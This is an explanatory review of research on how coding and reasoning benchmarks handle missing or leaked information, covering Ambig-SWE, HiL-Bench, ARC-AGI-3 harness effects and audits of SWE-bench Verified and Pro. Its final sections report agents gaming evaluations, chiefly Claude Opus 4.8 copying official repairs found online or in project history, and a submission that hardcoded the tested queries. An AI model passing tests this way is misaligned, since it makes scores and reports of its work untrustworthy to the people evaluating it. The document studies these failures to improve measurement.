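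### Software issues with the details removed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, ran this comparison on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real issue from one of 12 Python projects, with tests that check the repair. They called the three settings Full, Hidden and Interaction:

- In Full, the agent gets the original issue.
- In Hidden, it gets a summary by GPT-4o that keeps the technical terms but drops most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages.
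- In Interaction, it gets the summary and has to question a simulated user. This is also GPT-4o, which has the full issue and replies that it doesn't have the information if the issue doesn't contain the answer.

All six models did significantly better in Interaction than in Hidden, but significantly worse than in Full. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its Full performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80 per cent, Deepseek-v2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 per cent.

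These figures are ratios of two success rates, which makes the questions look more effective than they were. An agent that solved 50 per cent of the issues in Full, 30 per cent in Hidden and 40 per cent in Interaction would reach 80 per cent of its Full performance but recover only half of the 20 percentage points it lost between Full and Hidden.

Two other factors complicate the comparison. The simulated user knows which files need changing, which the agent isn't told in the Full setting. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5 per cent of the issues where it asked for file locations and 37.9 per cent of the others, but it chose when to ask, so the two groups may differ in difficulty. The issues are also public, and a model that saw them in training has a smaller drop in score when the report is shortened. In the Hidden setting, Qwen 3 Coder supplied some of the missing details from its own knowledge,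 which Vijayvargiya and colleagues think may have inflated its score.

The models also differed in how they questioned the user. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but they got similar amounts of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen and Deepseek asked straight away, sometimes about details that were in the code, and many of Deepseek's questions were too technical for the user to answer.

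### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to require questions in Interaction because the models otherwise almost never asked any. In a second experiment, they gave each model either the full issue or the summary at random and let it decide whether to ask, so a model that never asked would make the right choice half the time. They used three versions of the prompt that encouraged questions to different degrees, from a remark that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a warning that asking was critical to success.

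| Model and encouragement | Asked about a full issue | Failed to ask about a summary | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, weak | 8% | 44% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Deepseek-v2, weak | 30% | 31% | 69% |
| Deepseek-v2, strong | 4% | 94% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 93% | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, strong | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Llama asked questions about nearly every issue and Qwen asked none, so neither distinguished between the two kinds of issue. Deepseek asked less often when the prompt stressed that asking questions was critical.

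Even Claude's 89 per cent may overstate its ability to detect gaps. The summaries lack code snippets and error messages, so a model could recognise a summary by its appearance without working out what information is missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real vague reports contain more code, links and half-finished sentences than the artificial summaries.

Agents that search the web and write up their findings have the same weakness. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorted these agents' responses to incomplete queries into three groups: those that showed no sign of noticing the missing information, those that stated an assumption and continued, and those that asked. The first group was the largest for every agent. Stating an assumption didn't reliably improve the answer.

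*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) offers an explanation. A careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its text, but the text of an incomplete request doesn't show that anything is missing. Users also seldom know what information the model lacks. The model can then fill in a likely value without its answer looking wrong.

### Finding the one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) removes exactly one necessary fact from each of thousands of reasoning problems. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many she has left. The equation is y = x₀ − x₁, and only x₁ is known, so the right question is how many eggs she had at the start. The model picks its question from a list, which makes marking objective.

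Other problems involve logical rules about a person called Alice, or finding the shortest way to rearrange blocks when the starting position is only partly known. OpenAI's o1-preview picked a correct question for 91 per cent of the school maths word problems, 50 per cent of the logic problems and 42 per cent of the block problems. No model scored above 50 per cent on the logic or block problems. The maths problems had between three and four variables on average, compared with 38 for the logic problems and 46 for the block problems.

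These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the controls remain more useful. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its accuracy at choosing the question barely changed. Being able to solve the complete problem was evidently not enough to choose the right question. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep found a right question in 99.8 per cent of the logic problems and 93.9 per cent of the block problems, so the text contained the information the models needed to choose the question, and they failed to use it.

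Li and colleagues also let models answer "not sure". In a set of block problems where 41.8 per cent lacked a fact, GPT-4o gave this answer 0.7 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 4.6 per cent of the time. Models' ability to detect that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with their ability to name it, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29.

### Gaps that appear during the work

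An agent often can't tell what an instruction lacks until it has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks around this problem, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Each task contains three to five *blockers*, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory facts. One database task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, but the task doesn't define "quick".

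The agent can ask questions through a tool that stands in for a colleague. A language model behind the tool compares each question with a list of the blockers and returns the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5 per cent of the time without the tool, so guessing seldom helps.

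The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the answers supplied in advance and then with the tool. It also gives the share of blockers that the agent resolved by asking.

| Model | Queries: told everything | Queries: can ask | Blockers resolved | Software: told everything | Software: can ask | Blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
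| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models can do the tasks but lack judgement about when to ask. The fall is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent finds each of four blockers independently with probability 0.61, it finds all four in 0.61⁴ = 14 per cent of attempts. It finds all four in at least one of three attempts 36 per cent of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3 per cent on queries. An agent that resolves most blockers can therefore still fail most tasks, so the share of blockers resolved is a better measure of how well it asks.

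A second measure, Ask-F1, also counts wasted questions. It is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of blockers resolved, and precision, the share of questions that hit a blocker:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 8 per cent, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5 per cent. When Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on Ask-F1, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

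To test whether Claude finds the gaps during the work, the researchers removed its access to the database, leaving only the task description and the tool. On queries, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent. If a designer lets an agent ask questions only before it starts, the agent will therefore miss many that it needs to ask.

The HiL-Bench results look far worse than those of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, whose best model kept 89 per cent of its performance. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In Interaction, the agent was required to ask questions, its user would answer any question the issue covered, and many of the removed details may not have been essential. In HiL-Bench, the agent had to decide when to ask, the tool rejected broad questions, and any gap left unfilled caused the agent to fail the task.

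### Which missing details do the damage

An agent may not need a fact that was deleted from its instructions, or may find it elsewhere. *LHAW* (2026) therefore tests agents on shortened tasks and sorts the tasks into three classes by the results. A gap is *outcome-critical* if agents consistently fail without the missing information. Gaps in the second class lead agents to different results, and those in the third do no harm. The classification depends on the agents tested, because a better agent may find the missing fact by itself. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of information contribute to success in software tasks and used the results to train a model to ask more useful questions.

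For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a sales report. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In the sales report task, the complete version states which source of figures is authoritative, the ambiguous one refers only to "available sources", and a third gives no guidance on sources. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

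Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context made agents use an average of 66,600 more tokens without succeeding more often, perhaps because they had to compare possible sources. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with those constraints by 73.0 points. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three cases, which fits the idea that omissions are harder to notice.

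The experiment measures how much of an agent's good behaviour depended on the constraints being in the instruction. The 73-point fall is poor evidence that the agents were careless, because the scorer enforced every constraint of the complete version, including those the agent had never been told about. An agent with no hint that a data source is off limits can comply only by luck or unusual caution. The agents also got no reply when they asked questions, so the highest attainable score was lower in the incomplete versions.

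Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. They replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version:

J′ = (1 − C) · J + C · F,

where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, C is 1 if the agent asked, and F is the average success on the complete version. This assumes that the reply would supply everything and come in time. Even on that generous assumption, asking would mostly rescue unfinished work and leave most broken constraints as they were. Since the formula changes only runs with a question in them, most of the violations must have happened in runs where the agent never asked.

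The combination of model and harness that did best on complete tasks did not always do best on incomplete ones. So a designer who expects users to write short requests should also compare agents on short requests.

### One simulator that knows both sides

Researchers sometimes use one language model to write both sides of a simulated conversation, for example to study negotiation or to produce training data. An agent in such a conversation has no need to ask anything, because the same model also writes the other person's lines. In *Is this the real life? Is this just fantasy?* (2024), Xuhui Zhou and colleagues compared this setup, in which one model received both characters' private goals and information and wrote the whole dialogue, with one in which each character had its own model, which knew only that character's side.

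The characters written by the all-knowing model were much more successful at reaching their goals. Suppose two people must find out which friend they have in common. An author who has both address books can have the first speaker mention the right name at once and make it sound natural, while two separate speakers have to work through the possibilities. Success in the all-knowing simulation is therefore weak evidence that real people, or separate agents, would manage the same task.

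Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the all-knowing dialogues and then had it play one character at a time. Its conversations sounded more natural, but it hardly got better at reaching goals in cooperative scenarios. The problem is similar to that of the robots that copied a better-informed teacher, because the dialogues include the right remark but not the questions a speaker would need to ask first.

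Zhou and one of his co-authors, Maarten Sap, later worked on *Ambig-SWE*, which separates the two sides by giving the full issue only to the simulated user, so the agent doesn't already have the information it should ask for. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their simulated user may still be more cooperative than real ones.

### What the developer knew about the test

In all these experiments, researchers removed information to find out what effect that has. Some tests withhold information permanently, because supplying it would spoil the measurement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues for this on the grounds that a developer who knows the task can raise a system's score by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, so a high score need not reflect any general ability in the system. The score then results from the developer's intelligence,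 just as Russell and Norvig's clock resets itself for a trip because its maker foresaw the trip.

Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to its developer as well. He calls the ability to handle the second kind *developer-aware generalization*. If a developer writes a special rule for mazes with red tiles, the program's success in its first such maze doesn't show this ability, because the developer anticipated the tiles. To test for developer-aware generalization, the examiner has to keep the tasks secret from both the system and its developers.

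This is the purpose of a *private test set*, a collection of tasks that developers can't inspect. Chollet introduced one with his benchmark, ARC. In each ARC task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Keeping the test tasks private turned out not to be enough. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmark, explains why in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks and train on the solutions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, following ARC's colour code, which the prompt did not mention. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the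 model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but allows that the exposure may have been incidental rather than the result of training specifically for the test.

### A game without rules

The foundation's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games. Each turn, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, or a short animation of such grids. It then takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell.

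The prompt tells the agent that it is playing a game and should win, and how to reply. It doesn't explain what the keys do, which object the agent controls or what counts as winning, so the agent has to infer these from how the grid changes. The designers made the first level of each game easy so that players can learn the controls, and checked that a million steps of random play would not get past any later level. They also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would not help.

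The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public, who also received no instructions, and kept it only if at least two of them completed it. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games refers to this threshold, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve every game.

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

S = (h / a)²,

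with a cap slightly above 1. Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that plays the first three as efficiently as people and fails the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10 per cent.

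Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that exploring lowers the score sharply, because every extra action counts and the formula squares the ratio of human to agent actions. To limit the cost of testing, the foundation also stops an agent after five times the human number of actions on a level. A level finished at that limit would score (1/5)² = 4 per cent, so the cut-off has little effect on scores.

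The foundation takes h from people who were also playing for the first time, so it compares the agent with players who lacked the same information. This avoids the problem with the four-step pass mark for the redrawn mazes, which an agent without the map could meet only by luck. The comparison is still imperfect because h on a hard level comes only from people who completed it, and they were probably better than average players.

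To keep developers' knowledge out of the score, the foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models through their makers' servers, which carries a small risk of leakage, and the other half are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The foundation doesn't report official scores on the public games, and it released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

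Developers can also put their knowledge into the harness. The foundation had researchers build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the others. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. In another, it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that such harnesses are a poor way to measure general progress, and that models can perceive the grids well enough, since the right strategy was enough in the first game. The second conclusion is less certain, because the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its records of the game, which may have made up for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also holds that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning.

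### Two scores for one model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the games used to test such models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for OpenAI's new model on the same games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The two runs differed only in the harness and in how much the model was set to reason.

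In the *Standard harness*, the model writes notes and decides what to keep in them for later turns. In the *Provider Adapter harness*, OpenAI's software preserves the model's reasoning between turns in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The two harnesses therefore give the agent different memories, which Lu and colleagues call agent states.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
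|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The adapter adds 35.9 points at the maximum reasoning setting and 45.1 at the high setting. With the adapter, the reasoning setting makes almost no difference.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* bases the conclusion in its title mainly on the bottom row. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. On this reading, 62.7 per cent is the model's score, and the rest comes from the software around it. ARC Prize gives this view some support. It regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models, because they all get the same minimal interface,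 and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

On the other interpretation, the Standard harness handicaps the model. It supplies everything needed to solve a game, but the model loses anything it leaves out of its notes, much as the agent at the two doors loses information if it remembers only its latest reading. The people who set the baseline didn't have to reconstruct their train of thought from notes before every move. The adapter's memory functions are also not specific to these games, as far as ARC Prize describes them, so they give the model no information about keys or goals, unlike a harness with hand-written strategies. OpenAI takes this view in its launch announcement, presenting 99.9 per cent as Astra's score on the benchmark.

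Both figures measure a model together with a memory system. Astra probably did infer the rules of nearly all the games when run in the adapter, since nothing in the published description suggests that anyone gave it the rules. At the maximum setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation on that figure without naming the harness, although it comes from the adapter runs. The lower score shows that Astra does much worse when it has to choose what to write down for itself, which matters to anyone who plans to run it in their own simple software.

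The adapter changes at least two things at once, so we can't tell from the scores whether preserving the reasoning or condensing the conversation helps more. The run with reasoning switched off suggests that condensing the conversation matters a great deal, since that run should have little reasoning to preserve. Turning on each function separately could test this.

Comparisons between models need to use the same harness. According to TNW, the most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score. These results don't show how well Sol would have done with the adapter's memory.

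## Audits of benchmarks whose scorers know more than the agent was told

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a repair that someone has already made. Users of software projects on the website GitHub report bugs in short texts called *issues*. A programmer then submits a repair as a *pull request*, usually with new tests, and the project's maintainers discuss it before adding it to the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, who released SWE-bench in 2023, took 2,294 of these repairs from 12 Python projects and made each one into a task:

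1. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair.
2. It edits the code without seeing the pull request or the tests.
3. The scorer runs the tests that failed before the official repair and passed after it, to check whether the agent has solved the problem.
4. The scorer also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent has to pass both groups.

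The people who wrote the tests could see the official repair. They knew its function names and what the maintainers had agreed in the discussion, and they only needed to check that one repair. Tests written this way can reject other repairs that are just as good.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepts an argument called "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. An agent could reasonably make the argument work, but the maintainers chose to phase it out. The hidden test passes only if the function gives a warning in the exact 20 words they settled on in the pull request, including two software version numbers. An agent fails if it makes "copy" work or gives the same warning in other words, and nothing in the issue or the code indicates the required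 wording.

### Screening the tasks in 2024

To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue left out and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings on each scale and dropped every task that had a 2 or 3 on either scale or another major fault.

By this rule, 38.3 per cent of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1 per cent had unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3 per cent of the tasks in total, so at least 31.1 per cent had both faults (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3).

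These figures are probably too high, because one severe rating was enough to remove a task. If each of the three developers independently flagged one sound task in ten by mistake, the rule would discard 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent of them. OpenAI accepted this risk to be more confident in the tasks that remained. It chose 500 of those tasks and, with the SWE-bench team, released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

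With the best harness available, GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the new set, compared with 16 per cent of the original. Some of the rise is because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

### The tasks that models kept failing

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent, up only six points in six months. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems.

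| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that require one particular implementation ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of behaviour the issue doesn't mention ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One narrow test concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue asks for pylint's diagrams to show type information. The official repair added a function called "get_annotation", and the hidden tests import it by that name. A repair that draws the right diagrams using a function with a different name fails before the tests check any diagram.

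One task with a wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three issues with the same function, but the task description includes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI picked these 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent, or 25 to 50 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labelled "Flawed".

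The choice of problems also affects which flaws an audit can find. A sample of failures will include tests that are too strict, but it will mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

### A successor with longer instructions

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI companies. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The official repairs average 107 lines of code across four files.

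Deng and colleagues tried to close the gap between the issue and the tests by having people add a list of requirements to each task and, where needed, an interface that names the functions and classes the tests use. In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a backup source of book data for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements include the new function's name, which an agent could not have known from the original request, and a rule that the program should log a warning if Google Books returns more than one result.

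When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interfaces from the task descriptions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 per cent. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. But the agent also uses the removed text to learn which files to change and which cases to handle, so the tasks become harder without it even if the tests are fair. To separate the two effects, engineers would have to judge the failed repairs by hand.

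The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then also audited Pro. Its July 2026 report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, describes an automated filter that used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its own software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the total. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

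### Kinds of scorer defect

OpenAI sorted the defects in Pro into four kinds. *Overly strict* tests are the narrow tests of the earlier audit. *Underspecified* prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, as in the SymPy task. *Low-coverage* tests check too little, so incomplete repairs can pass. *Misleading* prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of an Open Library task that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly fails.

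Scale AI published a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89.

| Defect | Example | Effect on the score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests check something the instruction doesn't state | The name of an app must appear without ".app" | Too low | 141 |
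| The instruction contradicts the tests | The instruction describes one type of input and the test passes another | Too low | 15 |
| The tests are too lenient | A storage function that never stores anything passes | Too high | 34 |
| The instruction gives away the solution | The text says which block of code to change | Too high | 22 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | The tests can't run if the agent has edited a file that they also change | Mostly too low | 247 |
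| Other | | | 21 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66 per cent, is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 30 per cent because the two figures count different things. In 223 tasks, Dan and colleagues changed only files used for grading. Many of the other changes were short clarifications that a good agent may not have needed.

Missing requirements and narrow tests call for different remedies. A designer can state a missing requirement in a sentence. But if a test passes only code written like the official repair, telling the agent how to write it reveals part of the solution. Dan and colleagues therefore added missing behaviour to the instructions but not implementation details, and dropped tasks that would have needed such details. They also declined to change tests to fit wrong instructions.

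For each repair that came out of the engineers' review, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new instruction alone, without having seen the original task or the official repair. The repair counted only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks that the instruction and the code contain enough information for at least one competent programmer to pass.

The example with the app's name shows how small a missing detail can be. The task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an app called "Sample.app" had no readable name, the hidden test expected "Sample", but the instruction didn't say to remove the ending. Every agent Dan and colleagues tried on the original version failed. Once the instruction mentioned the ending, all five agents they tried passed. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier agent had failed 18, and all the leading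 agents now solve 15 of those 18. The auditors noticed some of the 27 because agents had failed them, so the proportion may not hold for the whole benchmark. The before-and-after comparison is still good evidence that these agents had lacked information rather than ability.

### Scores higher than the tasks should allow

If no agent could pass the 82 flawed problems in Verified, the highest possible score would be (500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9 per cent. Dan and colleagues write that leading systems have since saturated Verified, which means its scores no longer distinguish them. Any score above 83.6 per cent requires passing some of the 82 flawed problems, and a score of 95 per cent requires passing at least 57.

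There was already evidence in February that the ceiling could be exceeded. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, the attainable score is at least 89.8 per cent.

For Pro, a simple calculation gives a ceiling of 70 per cent, about ten points below the reported 80.3. This ceiling is too low because the tasks OpenAI counted as broken include those with lenient tests, which are too easy to pass. Leaving those out gives a fairer comparison.

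| | Review by agents and a researcher | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly too lenient | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score if nobody can pass those | 76.7% | 75.4% |

A model that scores 80.3 per cent has passed 587 tasks. To reach that score, a model that passed every other task would still need to pass 26 of the 170 tasks in the left-hand column, or 36 of the 180 in the right-hand one. A model that passed 90 per cent of the others would need to pass nearly half of the 170. So either some tasks in this group can be passed, or the models had information that the designers didn't intend to give them.

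Lucky guesses account for some of the excess. A programmer might well choose the name "get_annotation" without being told, and OpenAI accepts that some models might too. Guessing right on one flawed problem in five would raise the attainable score on Verified from 83.6 to 86.9 per cent. Some of these guesses are inferences from naming habits in the surrounding code, so the agent had the information and the auditors were too harsh. But an agent would not guess a 20-word warning message, and no agent succeeded on 18 of Dan and colleagues' 27 instructions before the repair.

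Lenient tests are common, but they explain less of the excess than one might expect. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed five models' repairs that had passed Verified's tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a repair for its style as well as for being wrong, so the rejections don't measure leniency alone. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) is more specific to leniency. It found wrong repairs that pass the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from Pro's repaired version. In one, a program meant to rewrite database queries contained only a list of the 16 queries in the tests.

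Lenient tests let a model pass tasks it hasn't solved, but they can't raise its score above the ceilings in the table, which already count every task outside the strict or misleading group as passed. A score could exceed its ceiling only if the tests for a task in that group were also lenient in some other respect, or were less strict than the reviewers thought.

The remaining possibility is that the model memorized the published repair during training. It would then have memorized the names and messages in the repair, which an underspecified issue leaves out.

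### Evidence that models remember the repairs

One problem GPT-5.2 solved comes from the web framework Django. The problem's tests require an "edit_only" parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 and decided to implement it. That information isn't in the issue but is in the release notes for Django 4.1, so an experienced Django programmer might have known it too.

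OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in Verified, for up to 15 turns each, and looked for details the questions hadn't supplied. All three could recite parts of some official repairs or problem descriptions word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the official repair and its exact line numbers. GPT-5 had the official repairs while it asked its questions and might have given details away, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

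Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models issues from Verified one piece at a time, and human experts checked the answers for facts that had not yet been shown. Each model gave specific facts of this kind for more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and details of the repair or the tests for more than 18 per cent. The larger figure includes file and function names, which a model can sometimes infer from the issue, so the smaller figure is stronger evidence of memorisation.

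*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models so little context that they should have been unable to find the files that needed editing. The models were six times better at finding these files on SWE-Bench-Verified than on comparison tasks. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models reproduce SWE-bench's official repairs far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark.

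A model that can recite a repair from memory may not need that memory to pass the test. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues disguised the problem. They reworded the issue, reordered functions, rewrote code near the bug without changing its behavior, and renamed things throughout the project. The Django class "QuerySet", for example, could become "LedgerSuite". Software translated the agent's commands back to the original names, so the bug and the tests stayed the same.

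The four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the new names lowered them most. The disguise might simply have made the code harder to understand, since "LedgerSuite" is a less helpful name than "QuerySet". To check, Chen and colleagues disguised tasks that were newer than the models. The models needed more steps, but their scores did not fall, so the disguise probably lowered scores on Verified by hiding something the models remembered. This could have included general familiarity with well-known projects as well as the repairs themselves, because the disguise hides both.

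Memory is therefore the best-supported explanation of how models pass tests in Verified that require unstated details, though guessing probably accounts for some of the easier cases. The evidence for memory is weaker for Pro. When OpenAI questioned models in February, it found fewer and milder cases of memorization on Pro, and no model recited a complete repair.

### Agents that looked up the answer

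Models taking the Pro test could often get the official repair more easily by looking it up. This is *leakage*, in which the agent receives information that the designer meant to withhold. It is the reverse of a missing requirement, and it makes the score too high instead of too low. A model can remember information that leaked into its training data or find information that leaked into the test environment.

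In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the second kind for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model. An AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at Pro's 731 tasks. In 57 per cent of them, Opus found the official repair or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it searched the project's stored history, which came with the code and still contained the later repair. In all, 63 per cent of its successes used a repair it had found.

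Jain then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed later history from their own environments, but Cursor was using older copies.

Opus had looked up the answers to 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 per cent of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when it couldn't look them up. If its other results stayed the same, it still passed about three-quarters of the tasks whose repairs it had previously copied. Dan and colleagues found a similar result with another leading model, which had copied official repairs on 351 tasks and still passed 237 of them when they blocked GitHub. An agent that copies a repair may well have been able to write one, but we can't tell from its score.

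Opus scored 73.0 per cent with the leaks closed, which is below both ceilings calculated for Pro, and 87.1 per cent with the leaks open, which is far above them. This fits the idea that leading models passed the broken tasks mainly by finding the official repair. But Opus is only one model, and the audits and Jain's runs don't show how it did on the broken tasks. Comparing Jain's records with OpenAI's list of broken tasks would settle that.

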